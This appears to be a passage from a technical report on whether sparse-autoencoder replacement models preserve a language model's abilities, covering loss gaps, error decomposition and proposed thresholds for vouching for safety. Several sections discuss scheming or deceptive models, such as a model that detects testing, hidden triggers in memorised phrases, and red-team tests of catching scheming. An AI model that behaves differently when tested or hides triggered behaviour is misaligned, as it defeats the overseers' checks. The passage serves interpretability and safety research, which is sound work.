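A benchmark can show more directly whether a replacement model has kept an ability. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with LLaVA-Next 7B, an open model that answers questions about images. It converts each image into a series of vectors, which its language model processes along with the question. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at five layers, using 1.5 billion tokens from images and their captions, and inserted them one layer at a time.

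The model was then tested on three sets of questions about images. MMMU and MMMU-Pro contain exam-style questions from many subjects, and A-OKVQA requires general knowledge about what a picture shows. When the SAE replaced only the activations at the image tokens, accuracy fell slightly. When it replaced the activations at every token, including the question and answer tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model no longer gave coherent responses.

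Yet the same SAEs had done well on the usual loss test. On held-out captions, with zero ablation as the baseline, Rajaram and colleagues found that the loss recovered was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. They think performance on the benchmarks probably collapsed because the SAEs had been trained mainly on captions and simple instructions, and then had to represent complex multiple-choice questions.

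The SAEs were also unusually sparse, with an average of five active features per token, compared with 64 to 320 in the studies in the table. Five features might be enough for a plain caption, where much of the wording is predictable, but too few to distinguish four similar answers to an exam question. Repeating the test with more active features, or with SAEs trained on exam questions, would help separate these explanations.

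The good result on image tokens is only weak evidence that the SAEs reconstruct those tokens well in the later layers. In a separate experiment, the researchers set the activations at all the image tokens to zero and asked the model to describe the image. Doing this in early layers was catastrophic, but doing it after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the descriptions. By then, the model has apparently moved the necessary information to the text tokens. Three of the five SAEs were at layers 16, 20 and 24, so even a very poor reconstruction of the image tokens there might have done little harm.

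A benchmark can also expose problems that a loss test misses. In a loss test, the model always receives the correct preceding text, even if its own predictions were wrong. When it writes a benchmark answer, each mistake becomes part of the text it has to continue. A replacement model that makes frequent small errors could therefore have a tolerable loss and still write nonsense.

The thresholds that Snell and colleagues measured give a rough prediction of whether a replacement model would keep its abilities on knowledge and mathematics tasks without images, though code would need its own test. For an OpenLLaMA model with a loss of 1.75 nats, the gaps that would reduce performance to chance ranged from 0.064 nats on MMLU to 0.234 on GSM8K. The sequential gap for Gemma with ReSAEs was at least 0.743 nats, more than three times the largest of these. The clean gap was at most 0.058 nats, below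 all of them. If Gemma had similar tolerances, someone relying on the clean test would conclude that the replacement kept at least some of each ability, when it would have lost them all running on its own.

Running the benchmarks themselves would be more reliable, and it is simple to do. A developer scores the original and the sequential replacement on the same questions and also reports the chance score. For example, guessing on four-option questions scores 25 per cent, so a fall from 60 to 40 per cent removes more than half of the score above chance.

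These studies report their figures for large commercial models in units other than nats. Gao and colleagues expressed their GPT-4 result, for an SAE at one layer, as a share of training compute. Ameisen and colleagues' figure of 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku measures reconstruction error, which can't be converted into a loss gap without running the replacement model. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are also much weaker than the best models available in late 2026. The sequential gaps in nats come from a model with nine billion parameters and cover at most a sixth of its layers.

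## What the remaining gap is made of

In recent open models, an SAE at a single layer typically leaves a gap of around 0.1 nats. That gap could come from computation the explanation leaves out, from damage done by the substitution, or from noise and memorised detail that no useful explanation needs to cover. The gap is one number, so it doesn't show how much each source contributes, and the sources have very different consequences for anyone who wants to vouch for the model.

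### Omitted computation, substitution damage and unneeded detail

Suppose a model tracks whether a message comes from a real user or a tester, and the SAE has no feature for this. The reconstruction drops the information, and the later layers predict worse wherever their predictions depend on it. When omitted computation causes the gap, the explanation is incomplete, and the missing part could be what makes the model dangerous.

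Substitution damage can appear even when the explanation is nearly right. Suppose one attention head adds 5.0 in some direction and another adds −4.8, so the later layers receive 0.2. If the explanation of the first head gives 4.5, which is 10 per cent too low, the later layers receive −0.3 instead. The sign has flipped, and the model's prediction may be badly wrong. Models also rescale the residual stream before each layer, so making one contribution too small makes all the others relatively larger.

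Delisle and Tan found a similar effect inside SAEs. When a model's activations vary mostly along one direction, several SAE features together reconstruct it, and their components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these features raises the loss sharply, so the feature looks important. But in four models, removing only the component outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent of the same increase, so most of the damage came from disrupting the cancellation. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important did not reappear when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start.

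Memorised text can also produce a gap. A large model may be able to reproduce many song lyrics and software licences word for word. A researcher could correctly explain that the model does this from memory without listing every passage, but a replacement model built from that explanation would predict the passages badly. If one token in a thousand comes from such a passage and the replacement's loss on it is 4 nats higher, this adds 0.004 nats to the gap. That equals the whole gap allowed for keeping 90 per cent of Chinchilla's compute.

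Leaving out noise is less likely to raise the loss. When features overlap in superposition, they interfere with each other and add small errors to the activations. These errors don't help the model predict the text, so leaving them out would not normally make its predictions worse, unless later layers had learned to correct for them. Leaving them out would still change the predictions, which raises the KL divergence.

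A developer can't dismiss memorised detail without examining it, because a rare phrase that triggers hidden behaviour would also be a memorised string and would add very little to the average gap.

### Clumsy ablation or a wrong explanation

Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* disagreed about how much of a gap comes from the substitution itself. One said it would be very bad if a different algorithm accounted for the unexplained half of a component's performance, but thought that some of the loss might come from "clumsiness in our ablations". Another saw no reason to attribute the error to anything but an important flaw in the explanation.

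The first participant answered that any ablation gives the model activations unlike those it normally receives. Replacing an activation with its mean changes the scale of the residual stream, and replacing it with one from another text can bring in strange information. The model may also depend on one attention head cancelling part of another's output.

In reply, the sceptic was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation or training a linear function on top of it, either of which might avoid the problem. A small correction should remove much of the gap if the later layers have trouble only because the reconstruction is slightly distorted, but no correction can restore missing information that those layers need and can't infer. Researchers have since tried both remedies.

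When the goal is to vouch for a model, anyone who blames the loss gap on the substitution has to prove it. An unexplained loss might be harmless, but a safety claim has to rule out that it is harmful.

### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

If the substitution did harm simply by disturbing the model, any disturbance of the same size should do about as much harm. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 with SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the SAE's reconstruction was.

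Across two million tokens, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. They increased the loss two to four times as much. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but Gurnee found that this did not account for the difference. Errors building up across the text did not account for it either, because the SAE still did more than twice the damage in almost every case when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token. Gurnee also compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, while others did far more. Tokens that were difficult at one layer tended to be difficult at others too.

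An early replication attempt showed that the result depends heavily on where in the model the SAE is applied. The attempt matched random errors to the SAE's errors by angle instead of length, and at the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, the random errors did far more damage than the SAE's.

The main explanation came from a better baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the effect disappeared in two follow-up studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations.

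Gurnee's random errors probably disrupted the model too little to be a fair baseline. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and a random error spreads evenly over all of them. If the later layers relied on only 100, about 13 per cent of the error's squared length would fall in those 100. Two real activations differ mostly in ways that occur in actual text, so an error that points from one towards the other is more likely to affect something the model uses.

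SAE errors therefore seem to do more harm because they change the content that the activation represents, so there is no need to assume an artefact peculiar to SAEs. Omitting part of the model's computation could cause such errors. For example, dropping a feature for French text would move the activation towards one from text in another language. But wrongly activating a feature for German would produce a similar error, so the experiment can't distinguish missing information from false information.

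### What larger dictionaries would leave behind

Gao and colleagues' scaling experiments suggested that missing features are not the only cause of the gap. If they were, a large enough SAE should remove it, but as the researchers added features, the reconstruction error fell towards a level above zero. They speculated that the rest might be structure too dense for sparse features to capture, such as random noise.

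Engels and colleagues looked at what this error contains. They took the error vector *e* = *x* − *x̂* and fitted a matrix *B* that predicts as much of it as possible from the activation *x*. This splits the error in two:

linear error = *Bx*

nonlinear error = *e* − *Bx*.

A missing feature should show up mostly in the linear error, because its contribution to the activation lies along a fixed direction and a linear map can recover much of it. In SAEs for Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, such a map predicted about half of the error vector, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent.

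They then compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, each with about 60 active features. As the dictionary grew, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. The curve they fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so they project that some linear error would remain even in a very large SAE. This gives three components:

| Component | How Engels and colleagues identify it | Projection for larger dictionaries |
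|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Linear error that shrinks as the dictionary grows | Falls towards zero |
| Remaining linear error | Linear error left where the fitted curve levels off | Stays constant |
| Nonlinear error | Error that the linear map can't predict | Stays constant |

The projection assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested SAEs and that the number of active features stays fixed. At some other layers, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as the dictionary grew.

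The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer missing features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues started from an SAE with 16,000 features, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the nonlinear error could still contain many features worth finding.

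The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, it closed a share of the loss gap roughly proportional to the size of that error.

If half the error never shrinks and accounts for half the gap, adding features can at best halve the gap. A gap of 0.1 nats would fall to 0.05, which would raise the compute-equivalent fraction from 11 to 30 per cent on the published Chinchilla curve. Allowing more features to be active at once might reduce the gap further, but would give researchers more to interpret at every token.

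It is still unclear what the nonlinear error consists of. The abstract of another version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes "introduced error", meaning error that the SAE itself creates. If so, part of the gap would be substitution damage. Choosing the wrong features from the SAE's dictionary doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Engels and colleagues chose features with a slower, more accurate algorithm, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

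The model may also store some information in a form that an SAE can't represent well. In earlier work, Engels and others found circular representations, which no single direction can capture, in two language models. If the model stores information in such a form, the nonlinear error would include omitted computation, and a larger SAE of the same kind might never recover it.

Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs mostly have trouble with the same tokens as small ones. A developer could therefore train a small SAE first, find the tokens it reconstructs badly, and check whether they have anything to do with dangerous behaviour.

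### Retraining the model around the explanation

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* tried the first remedy from the dialogue. The researchers froze both the SAE and the original model, then added a small trainable correction to the weight matrices of the later layers, so that

*Wx* becomes *Wx* + *ABx*.

*A* and *B* are thin matrices with far fewer entries than *W*. They were trained on 15 million tokens to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with the SAE in place. This closed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss gap in Gemma models, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats.

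In these experiments the corrections came only after the SAE, so the later layers received the same reconstruction as before. Either they adapted to a slightly distorted signal, or they learned to infer what was missing. For example, an SAE might lack a feature for legal text but keep features for "contract" and "clause", from which the retrained layers could infer that the text is legal. The gap would shrink in both cases, but in the second the explanation would still leave out something the original model used.

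Correcting only the layer right after the SAE achieved much of the benefit, and most of the improvement came on tokens where the loss was already low. This suggests that much of the repair was fairly simple, and the later layers may mostly have adjusted to the distortion without recovering many lost abilities. The evidence is indirect, though, and a simple repair could also recover lost information, for example by inferring legal text from two related features.

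As a control, researchers could apply the same retraining to an SAE with nearly random features, like those Korznikov and colleagues built. If retraining closed as much of the gap for that SAE, the smaller gap would be weak evidence that the explanation is good. Researchers could also change individual features and check whether the retrained model responds as the original does.

Compensation is a bigger concern when several SAEs are in place. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, retraining cut the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats, raising the typical probability of the right token from 0.04 to 6.2 per cent. With three SAEs, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, below the loss with a single SAE and no retraining. But with several SAEs, the corrections could also change layers before an SAE, so the model could learn to produce activations that are easier for the SAEs to reconstruct. That would make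 the model more interpretable but wouldn't explain how the original worked.

### Adding a linear map to the explanation

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tried something close to the second remedy. It pruned the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B to around 50 active neurons at a time and trained a linear map to correct their output. With this correction, the pruned MLPs had lower KL divergence than transcoders, and the same pattern appeared in other models.

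This repair can compensate less than retraining the later layers can, because the map receives only the output of the remaining neurons and can't carry out complicated computation. It could still estimate what the missing neurons would usually have added, so it must count as part of the explanation. For a model of this size, the map has several million entries that nobody has interpreted.

Adding further trained terms improved the reconstruction without lowering the KL divergence. Some of what an MLP produces therefore has little effect on the model's predictions, so an explanation can leave it out, and its omission can't account for much of the remaining gap.

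The pruned neurons were a more faithful replacement, but not always a more readable one. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, researchers picked the feature that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the phrase 75.6 per cent of the time for transcoders and almost never for neurons. A smaller KL divergence can therefore come with a less informative explanation of particular concepts.

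However, some of the features that make transcoders readable may not describe the MLP's mechanism. Many transcoder features closely matched individual neurons. The others varied more between training runs and responded to small changes in the input differently from the MLP. They might reflect patterns in the text that help reconstruct the MLP's output without being steps in the computation that produced it.

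Delisle and Tan's correction for Qwen, which lets the dominant direction bypass the SAE, is easier to accept as an improvement in the explanation. It adds only one number per position, and with it the SAE reconstructed the rest of the activation with a third less error. The model's weights stayed the same, so the later layers could not adapt, and the smaller loss gap must come from a more accurate reconstruction.

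### When the substitution lowers the loss

A substitution can also improve a model's predictions. In the early layers of the diffusion language models that Wang and colleagues tested, it lowered the loss when few features were active, even though an SAE with more active features reconstructs the activations better.

One possible reason is that an SAE with few active features keeps the most common patterns and filters out details that mislead the later layers. Diffusion models may produce more of these details because they work from text with many words missing. Such filtering would also explain why allowing more features removes the benefit, since the misleading details then get through.

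A loss gap can hide a missing computation. If filtering lowers the loss by 0.03 nats and the missing computation raises it by 0.05, the measured gap is only 0.02. KL divergence would count both changes as errors.

A negative gap can occur without a good explanation of the model. At the attention site in Gemma-7B where Rajamanoharan and colleagues found negative gaps, even mean ablation lowered the loss, though it explains nothing about what the model does there.

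## The thresholds that have been proposed

Nobody can yet say how much of a loss gap comes from missing computation, so anyone who wants to vouch for a model has to decide how small the whole gap must be. The most explicit attempt to name a number is in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were sceptical, Neel Nanda was more hopeful, and Oliver Habryka moderated. They didn't agree on a threshold, but most later criteria have a precursor in the discussion.

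### Where 99 per cent came from

The dispute started with a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. Researchers in Nanda's mentoring programme had described its function as copy suppression, which makes the model less likely to repeat a token from earlier in the text. When they restricted the head to this behaviour, it kept 77 per cent of its effect on the loss. Under a more specific version of the account, it kept only 30 to 40 per cent. Nanda considered the copy suppression account the best existing explanation of what one component does on all kinds of text.

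Shlegeris replied that 30 to 40 per cent wasn't a complete explanation, and that the standard might be more like "many nines of reliability". He reasoned that, with mean ablation as the zero point, GPT-2 Small's loss is already most of the way to GPT-4's. Leo Gao later made the same argument against zero ablation.

Greenblatt proposed a threshold of about 99 per cent for large models, based on what he called "napkin math". He measured performance on web text and counted a unigram or bigram model as zero. He estimated that if an explanation of GPT-4 covered less than 98 per cent on this scale, the explained version would perform like GPT-3.5, but he said the figure was approximate and that he should double-check it. He worried that an explanation covering 90 per cent might include only things that posed no safety concern. It might also include some of what was new in GPT-4, but no one could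 tell from the score.

Nanda suggested measuring the share of the loss difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that is recovered instead. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the same number. Suppose a unigram model has a loss of 7 nats, GPT-2 a loss of 3 and GPT-4 a loss of 2. A gap of 0.1 nats from GPT-4 then corresponds to 98 per cent recovered on the unigram scale and 90 per cent on the GPT-2 scale. The second figure is a better warning to readers, but someone still has to decide whether 0.1 nats is acceptable.

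In the comments, Greenblatt clarified that the 99 per cent refers to the loss that someone can explain in human terms for some component of the model. This is a stricter requirement than loss recovered by an SAE, which calculates its feature values from the activation. Researchers could estimate those values only roughly from written descriptions such as "phrases about things being flawed", so the loss gap would presumably be larger. Greenblatt added that for practical tasks the right target could be much higher or much lower than 99 per cent.

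### Reconstructing the estimate

Greenblatt didn't publish his calculation, but a reconstruction with illustrative losses gives a similar answer. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, a bigram model 5 and a unigram model 7. The range that counts as 100 per cent is then 3 nats with the bigram baseline or 5 nats with the unigram baseline. With 4 nats as a compromise, an explanation that covers 98 per cent leaves a gap of 0.08 nats. On the published Chinchilla curve, the replacement's loss then matches that of a model trained with 16 per cent of the original compute. The figure would be 24 per cent with the bigram baseline and 11 per cent with the unigram baseline.

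A model trained with a sixth of the compute could plausibly be the previous generation, so the reconstruction supports Greenblatt's estimate for a model like Chinchilla. It doesn't support using the same percentage for stronger models. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model with a reducible loss of 0.1 nats, which would take about 360 times Chinchilla's compute to train, and keeps the range at 4 nats for simplicity.

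| Performance explained | Loss gap (nats) | Compute kept, reducible loss 0.247 | Compute kept, reducible loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.2% | less than 0.01% |
| 98% | 0.08 | 16% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 38% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 90% | 77% |

A 99 per cent explanation of the stronger model keeps less of the compute than a 98 per cent explanation of the weaker one. The threshold for the stronger model would have to be 99.6 per cent to keep 38 per cent of the compute in both cases.

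Stating the threshold in compute avoids this problem. In April 2024, a sceptic of SAEs proposed that researchers try to explain more than 75 per cent of the training compute of even a tiny part of a realistic language model, using as much labour as they liked. The percentage describes how the whole model would perform if the same method worked equally well on every part. On the Chinchilla curve, keeping 75 per cent of the compute allows a gap of 0.011 nats, or 99.7 per cent on the 4-nat scale. With a reducible loss of 0.1 nats, the same threshold allows 0.0045 nats, or 99.9 per cent. The sceptic estimated about a 5 per cent chance that this sort of ambitious interpretability would fully succeed before AI greatly speeds up the research.

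OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 falls well short of this. Using it reduces the model's performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. If that corresponds to a loss gap of 0.105 nats, as on the Chinchilla curve, the SAE would score about 97.4 per cent on the 4-nat scale. That is slightly below Greenblatt's 98 per cent line, and the SAE covers only one layer.

### More nines, or no single threshold

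Nanda was unconvinced that an explanation needs anything like 99 per cent to be useful. But he thought something like 99.9 per cent would be needed for enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one. He was fairly pessimistic about reaching that figure.

Shlegeris doubted that enumerative safety has a single threshold. He thought the interesting question was how much more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous, and how this likelihood ratio grows with the share of features explained.

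A simple model shows how it might grow. Suppose that researchers examine a share *c* of a model's components and would always recognise a dangerous mechanism in a component they examined. If the mechanism is in one component at random, they miss it with probability 1 − *c*. They never raise a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio after finding nothing is

1 / (1 − *c*).

This ratio is 10 if the researchers examine 90 per cent of the components, 100 at 99 per cent and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. Each additional nine makes the evidence ten times as strong. The number of nines a developer needs depends on how likely danger was to begin with and how much risk is acceptable. Reducing the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires a ratio of about 111, so the researchers must examine 99.1 per cent of the components.

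Other evidence can lower this figure. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes interpretability as a complement to other safety work, such as adversarial training and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. If the other tests supply a likelihood ratio of 10, interpretability needs to supply only 11, which means examining 91 per cent of the components. But the ratios multiply only if the tests would fail independently. Two behavioural tests may both fail on a model that detects when someone is testing it, so interpretability is most valuable if it doesn't share this weakness.

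The required share also depends on how much of the model takes part in the dangerous behaviour. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the dialogue, suggested that if at least 1 per cent of a model's circuits were involved in scheming, researchers who could recognise such circuits would normally find one by checking several hundred at random. At exactly 1 per cent, a sample of 460 would miss them all only about 1 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. If only one circuit in a million were involved, reaching the same ratio would require checking 990,000 circuits.

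These percentages are shares of components, so they don't translate directly into loss. A component that matters on only a few tokens adds almost nothing to the loss gap, but it counts as much as any other in a search.

The simple model also assumes that researchers always recognise a dangerous mechanism, an assumption that is hard to test. Shlegeris considered a test in which one team builds models that scheme and another looks for the scheming with interpretability tools. If the first team may use only ordinary training methods, its models might be easier to catch than naturally deceptive ones. If it may use any method, it can design models specifically to defeat the tools. He didn't see how to avoid making the test either too easy or too hard. Greenblatt thought that even if the field went well, interpretability evidence was unlikely to give him a likelihood ratio above 10 against scheming.

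### Whether the important differences are in a few places

Nanda found Greenblatt's comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, but objected that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably don't differ by the same small amount everywhere. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference came from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, an explanation could account for those places and still leave a large gap elsewhere.

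He tentatively extended this to most of the difference between the models. He recalled from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in having more tokens with a loss near zero. The paper only partly supports his view, because the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, not just one.

If Nanda is right, a large gap doesn't prove that an explanation has missed anything dangerous, and a small gap is less reassuring too. An explanation that scores 99.9 per cent on the 4-nat scale could still lack eight abilities that each matter on one token in 10,000. Concentrated differences are therefore a reason to test the places that matter most directly, whatever the overall threshold.

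In the comments, Arthur Conmy raised the related objection that a new model's dangerous abilities might appear abruptly, as in a phase change. An explained version of the new model could then keep those abilities even if its loss were well above the old model's, which would make Greenblatt's comparison too strict. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would matter much.

The emergence thresholds measured in ordinary models support Greenblatt's position, since they suggest that newly gained abilities are lost first. Conmy's objection holds only if a damaged large model keeps abilities that an ordinary model with the same loss lacks. A developer can check this by running the replacement on the relevant tasks.

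Nanda also doubted that 99 per cent was achievable. He expected a model to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. In the comments, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that existing methods could reach 99 per cent only by including a large fraction of the model, even when explaining a single behaviour. He thought this probably reflected how messy models are. The alignment researcher John Wentworth instead blamed primitive methods, and thought researchers should keep investigating the unexplained part until they reached 99 per cent. He considered that figure a reasonable everyday rule, but thought many nines were necessary when a lot of information is involved.

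This disagreement is about whether anyone can meet the threshold. If Shah is right that models are too messy, a 99 per cent explanation may be too large for anyone to understand, but that wouldn't make a 90 per cent explanation good enough to vouch for a model. Shah was pessimistic about enumerative safety, but he doubted that interpretability needs a 99 per cent explanation to be useful in other ways.

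### Matching a smaller model

A comparison with a smaller model can replace the percentage. Greenblatt said he would be "super impressed" if researchers could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 Medium well enough that the model performed as well as GPT-2 Small when they applied the same approach to every component. This criterion requires only the losses of two models on the same text, not an ablation baseline or a scaling curve.

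The result depends heavily on which smaller model the developer chooses. If the original has siblings with a half, a tenth and a hundredth of its compute, the same replacement might do better than the smallest sibling but worse than the other two. A safety standard would have to specify the sibling's share of the compute, which makes it another form of compute threshold.

Matching the smaller model is also only a minimum. If the explained version of GPT-4 performs exactly like GPT-3.5, all the abilities that GPT-3.5 lacks could be in the unexplained part, which is the situation Greenblatt wanted to exclude. Showing that the explanation covers some of these abilities requires the explained version to do better than GPT-3.5, preferably on tasks where the two original models differ most.

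Greenblatt considered the hope that today's low percentages would improve automatically on bigger models. The idea is that each percentage point of loss represents more training compute higher up the scaling curve, so small models could be the harder case. He was sceptical and expected bigger models to be harder to explain, but he still wanted precise results on small models to show where the field stands.

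### Explaining an advantage on hard tasks

Shlegeris proposed a test based on tasks that a large model does far better than a small one. Researchers would study the large model, write down an explanation of how it does the task, and add that explanation to the small model. The explanation passes if the small model then gets 80 per cent of the way to the large model's performance. The main advantage over a loss threshold is that the explanation earns no credit for knowledge the small model already had.

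The score can be written as

share of advantage explained = (*S*<sub>explained</sub> − *S*<sub>small</sub>) / (*S*<sub>large</sub> − *S*<sub>small</sub>),

where each *S* is a score on the task. Greenblatt gave an example with interview-level problems from the programming benchmark APPS, on which GPT-4 might solve 50 per cent and GPT-3.5 20 per cent. He would be impressed by an explanation that reached 40 per cent. This is 80 per cent of GPT-4's score, but only two thirds of its advantage. Explaining 80 per cent of the advantage would require a score of 44 per cent.

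Nanda restated the idea as a search for a circuit, a small set of components that does the task. Researchers would replace everything outside the circuit with activations from other texts and check whether the model kept 80 per cent of its advantage, for example on hard MMLU questions. He expected a large enough circuit to always pass, so the interesting question was whether a small one would.

Shlegeris didn't think this version was sufficient. Even if a few attention heads produced the behavior by themselves, researchers would still have to show that they had correctly described what those heads do. Nanda agreed that a circuit isn't an explanation until someone has given its parts a meaning.

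Nanda also had doubts about using MMLU, because the factual knowledge it requires is probably spread over many MLP layers. Studying a single pair of prompts might narrow the search, but it would bring in irrelevant influences that normally average out over many prompts, such as one name being more common than another. Greenblatt thought the project looked much harder than anything the field had done. He added in the comments that keeping 80 per cent of a task score is much harder than recovering 80 per cent of the loss on web text, since task performance tends to be sensitive to small errors.

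For vouching, this test has the same limitation as any list of tasks, because it misses dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test.

### Explaining only the parts that matter for safety

Researchers could also apply a strict threshold to part of the model. Greenblatt's list of hopes for interpretability includes explaining more than 98 per cent of the safety-relevant components and leaving the rest unexplained. He thought it seemed very hard to explain these components so precisely without understanding the others. A developer would also need to know which components are relevant to safety, which is difficult when they are explaining the model to find out whether it contains anything dangerous.

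Another hope on the list is to rule out bad behaviour without understanding much of the model. Developers already do this to some extent when a model writes out its reasoning, by checking the steps for harmful plans. An SAE's features might allow a similar check inside the model. Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect this to work, since the part the features leave out could contain plenty of interesting computation. He wanted researchers to test the idea directly.

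Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, guessed that most of the field doesn't rely on explaining nearly all of a model's performance. In the comments on the dialogue, he described a use that requires much less. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "humans believe this statement", and the two agree on every example that people can label. A classifier trained on these examples could learn either one. Researchers who roughly understood the features could accept a statement only if all the candidate features marked it as true, or reject a feature that seemed to depend on social reasoning.

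Greenblatt thought that in practice there might be 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear dividing line. There might also be no feature for actual truth at all. Researchers can measure whether the method works on cases where they know the answer, so it needs no loss threshold. But if it worked, it would give them a lie detector for certain statements, and wouldn't show that the rest of the model is safe.

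### Choosing a scale of precision

Dmitry Vaintrob thinks researchers should decide how precise an explanation is meant to be before they judge it. In *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), he argues that researchers can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. An exact account would have to include noise in the training data, random choices during training and the small errors that arise when a network approximates a mathematical function.

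It would also have to include every memorised passage. Vaintrob gives the example of a line from niche fan fiction that a few dozen people have quoted online. The line may appear in both the training and test text, so memorising it lowers the test loss even though it is hardly worth explaining.

He suggests a natural scale for each model: the difference between its loss and that of a much stronger model. For Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, the stronger model could be Claude 5, which didn't exist when he wrote. If raising a model's loss by this amount makes a behaviour disappear, the behaviour probably isn't very general.

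In the experiment, the researcher picks a loss *L* higher than the original model's, produces a degraded version of the model with that loss, and runs the interpretability experiment on it. Earlier training checkpoints could serve as degraded versions, but Vaintrob thinks models often learn less general behaviour first, so a checkpoint may have kept the wrong behaviour.

Vaintrob prefers to start from the finished model and look for nearby weights with loss *L*. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does this by alternating ordinary training steps with random noise. The training steps lower the loss and the noise raises it, so the amount of noise determines where the loss settles. Behaviour that takes a lot of information to store but barely lowers the loss should disappear first. Vaintrob estimates that the method takes more compute than fine-tuning the model but less than retraining it.

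He would consider it a huge success if a feature-by-feature interpretation of Claude 5 performed about as well as Claude 2, and an even bigger one if it performed as well as a Claude 5 degraded to Claude 2's loss. The degraded model may be a fairer comparison than an ordinary smaller model, because it and the interpretation both come from Claude 5.

The natural scale, the difference in loss between the model under study and a stronger one, would be too lenient a threshold for vouching. If the stronger model has ten times the compute, the Chinchilla curve puts that difference at 30 per cent of the weaker model's reducible loss. A replacement with a gap that large would perform only as well as a model trained with 18 per cent of the compute used for the model under study. A stronger comparison model would allow an even larger gap.

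The degradation could also remove what a safety researcher is looking for. A memorised phrase that triggers hidden behaviour takes up storage but hardly affects the loss, so the noise might erase it early. An accurate explanation of the degraded model would then miss the trigger in the original. A developer could avoid this by deploying the degraded model, if it performed well enough.

Vaintrob presents the method as a way to study general mechanisms rather than as a safety test, and isn't sure that loss is the best measure of precision. Fine-tuning changes a model's loss unpredictably, and some models can lower their loss just by becoming more confident in their top predictions.

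### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the rule of thumb with a mathematical guarantee. They use measurements of a model's SAE replacement to derive an upper limit on the model's average loss. If the limit is low enough, they conclude that the SAE has preserved enough of the model's predictive behaviour to certify the model.

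They first run the SAE on calibration text and collect every feature that ranks among the most active at any position. The replacement model may use only features from this pool. On average over all text of the same kind,

*R*(*M*) ≤ *R*(*h*) + *ε* + Δ*η*.

*R*(*M*) is the loss of the original model and *R*(*h*) the loss of the replacement. The term *ε* is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and a version whose SAE can use all its features. The last term covers passages that need a feature from outside the pool. Their share is *η*, and each can change the loss by at most Δ.

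Ordinary cross-entropy loss has no maximum, so Δ would be infinite. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix the model's predictions equally with a uniform guess before calculating the loss, so that no token can have a probability of zero. They measure this loss in bits, each equal to 0.693 nats. For Llama-3-8B, it can range from about 1 to 18 bits, and a uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits. Because of the mixing, these losses aren't directly comparable with ordinary ones, even after conversion to nats.

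The developer can measure the terms only on a sample of *N* passages, so the certificate adds a margin for sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. With 10,000 passages and an SAE at layer 30, Llama-3-8B had these results:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 5.29 |
| Loss of the replacement | 6.21 |
| Average absolute difference | 0.92 |
| Upper limit from the certificate | 7.92 |
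| Upper limit from the stricter version | 13.74 |
| Uniform guess | 16.97 |

The stricter version must hold for every pool of the same size, which makes its margin much larger. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous when the limit is below the loss of a uniform guess. In a separate test with 5,008 passages, the stricter limit for Llama was 16.46 bits, just low enough to pass, although the original model's measured loss was only 5.30 bits. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also passed.

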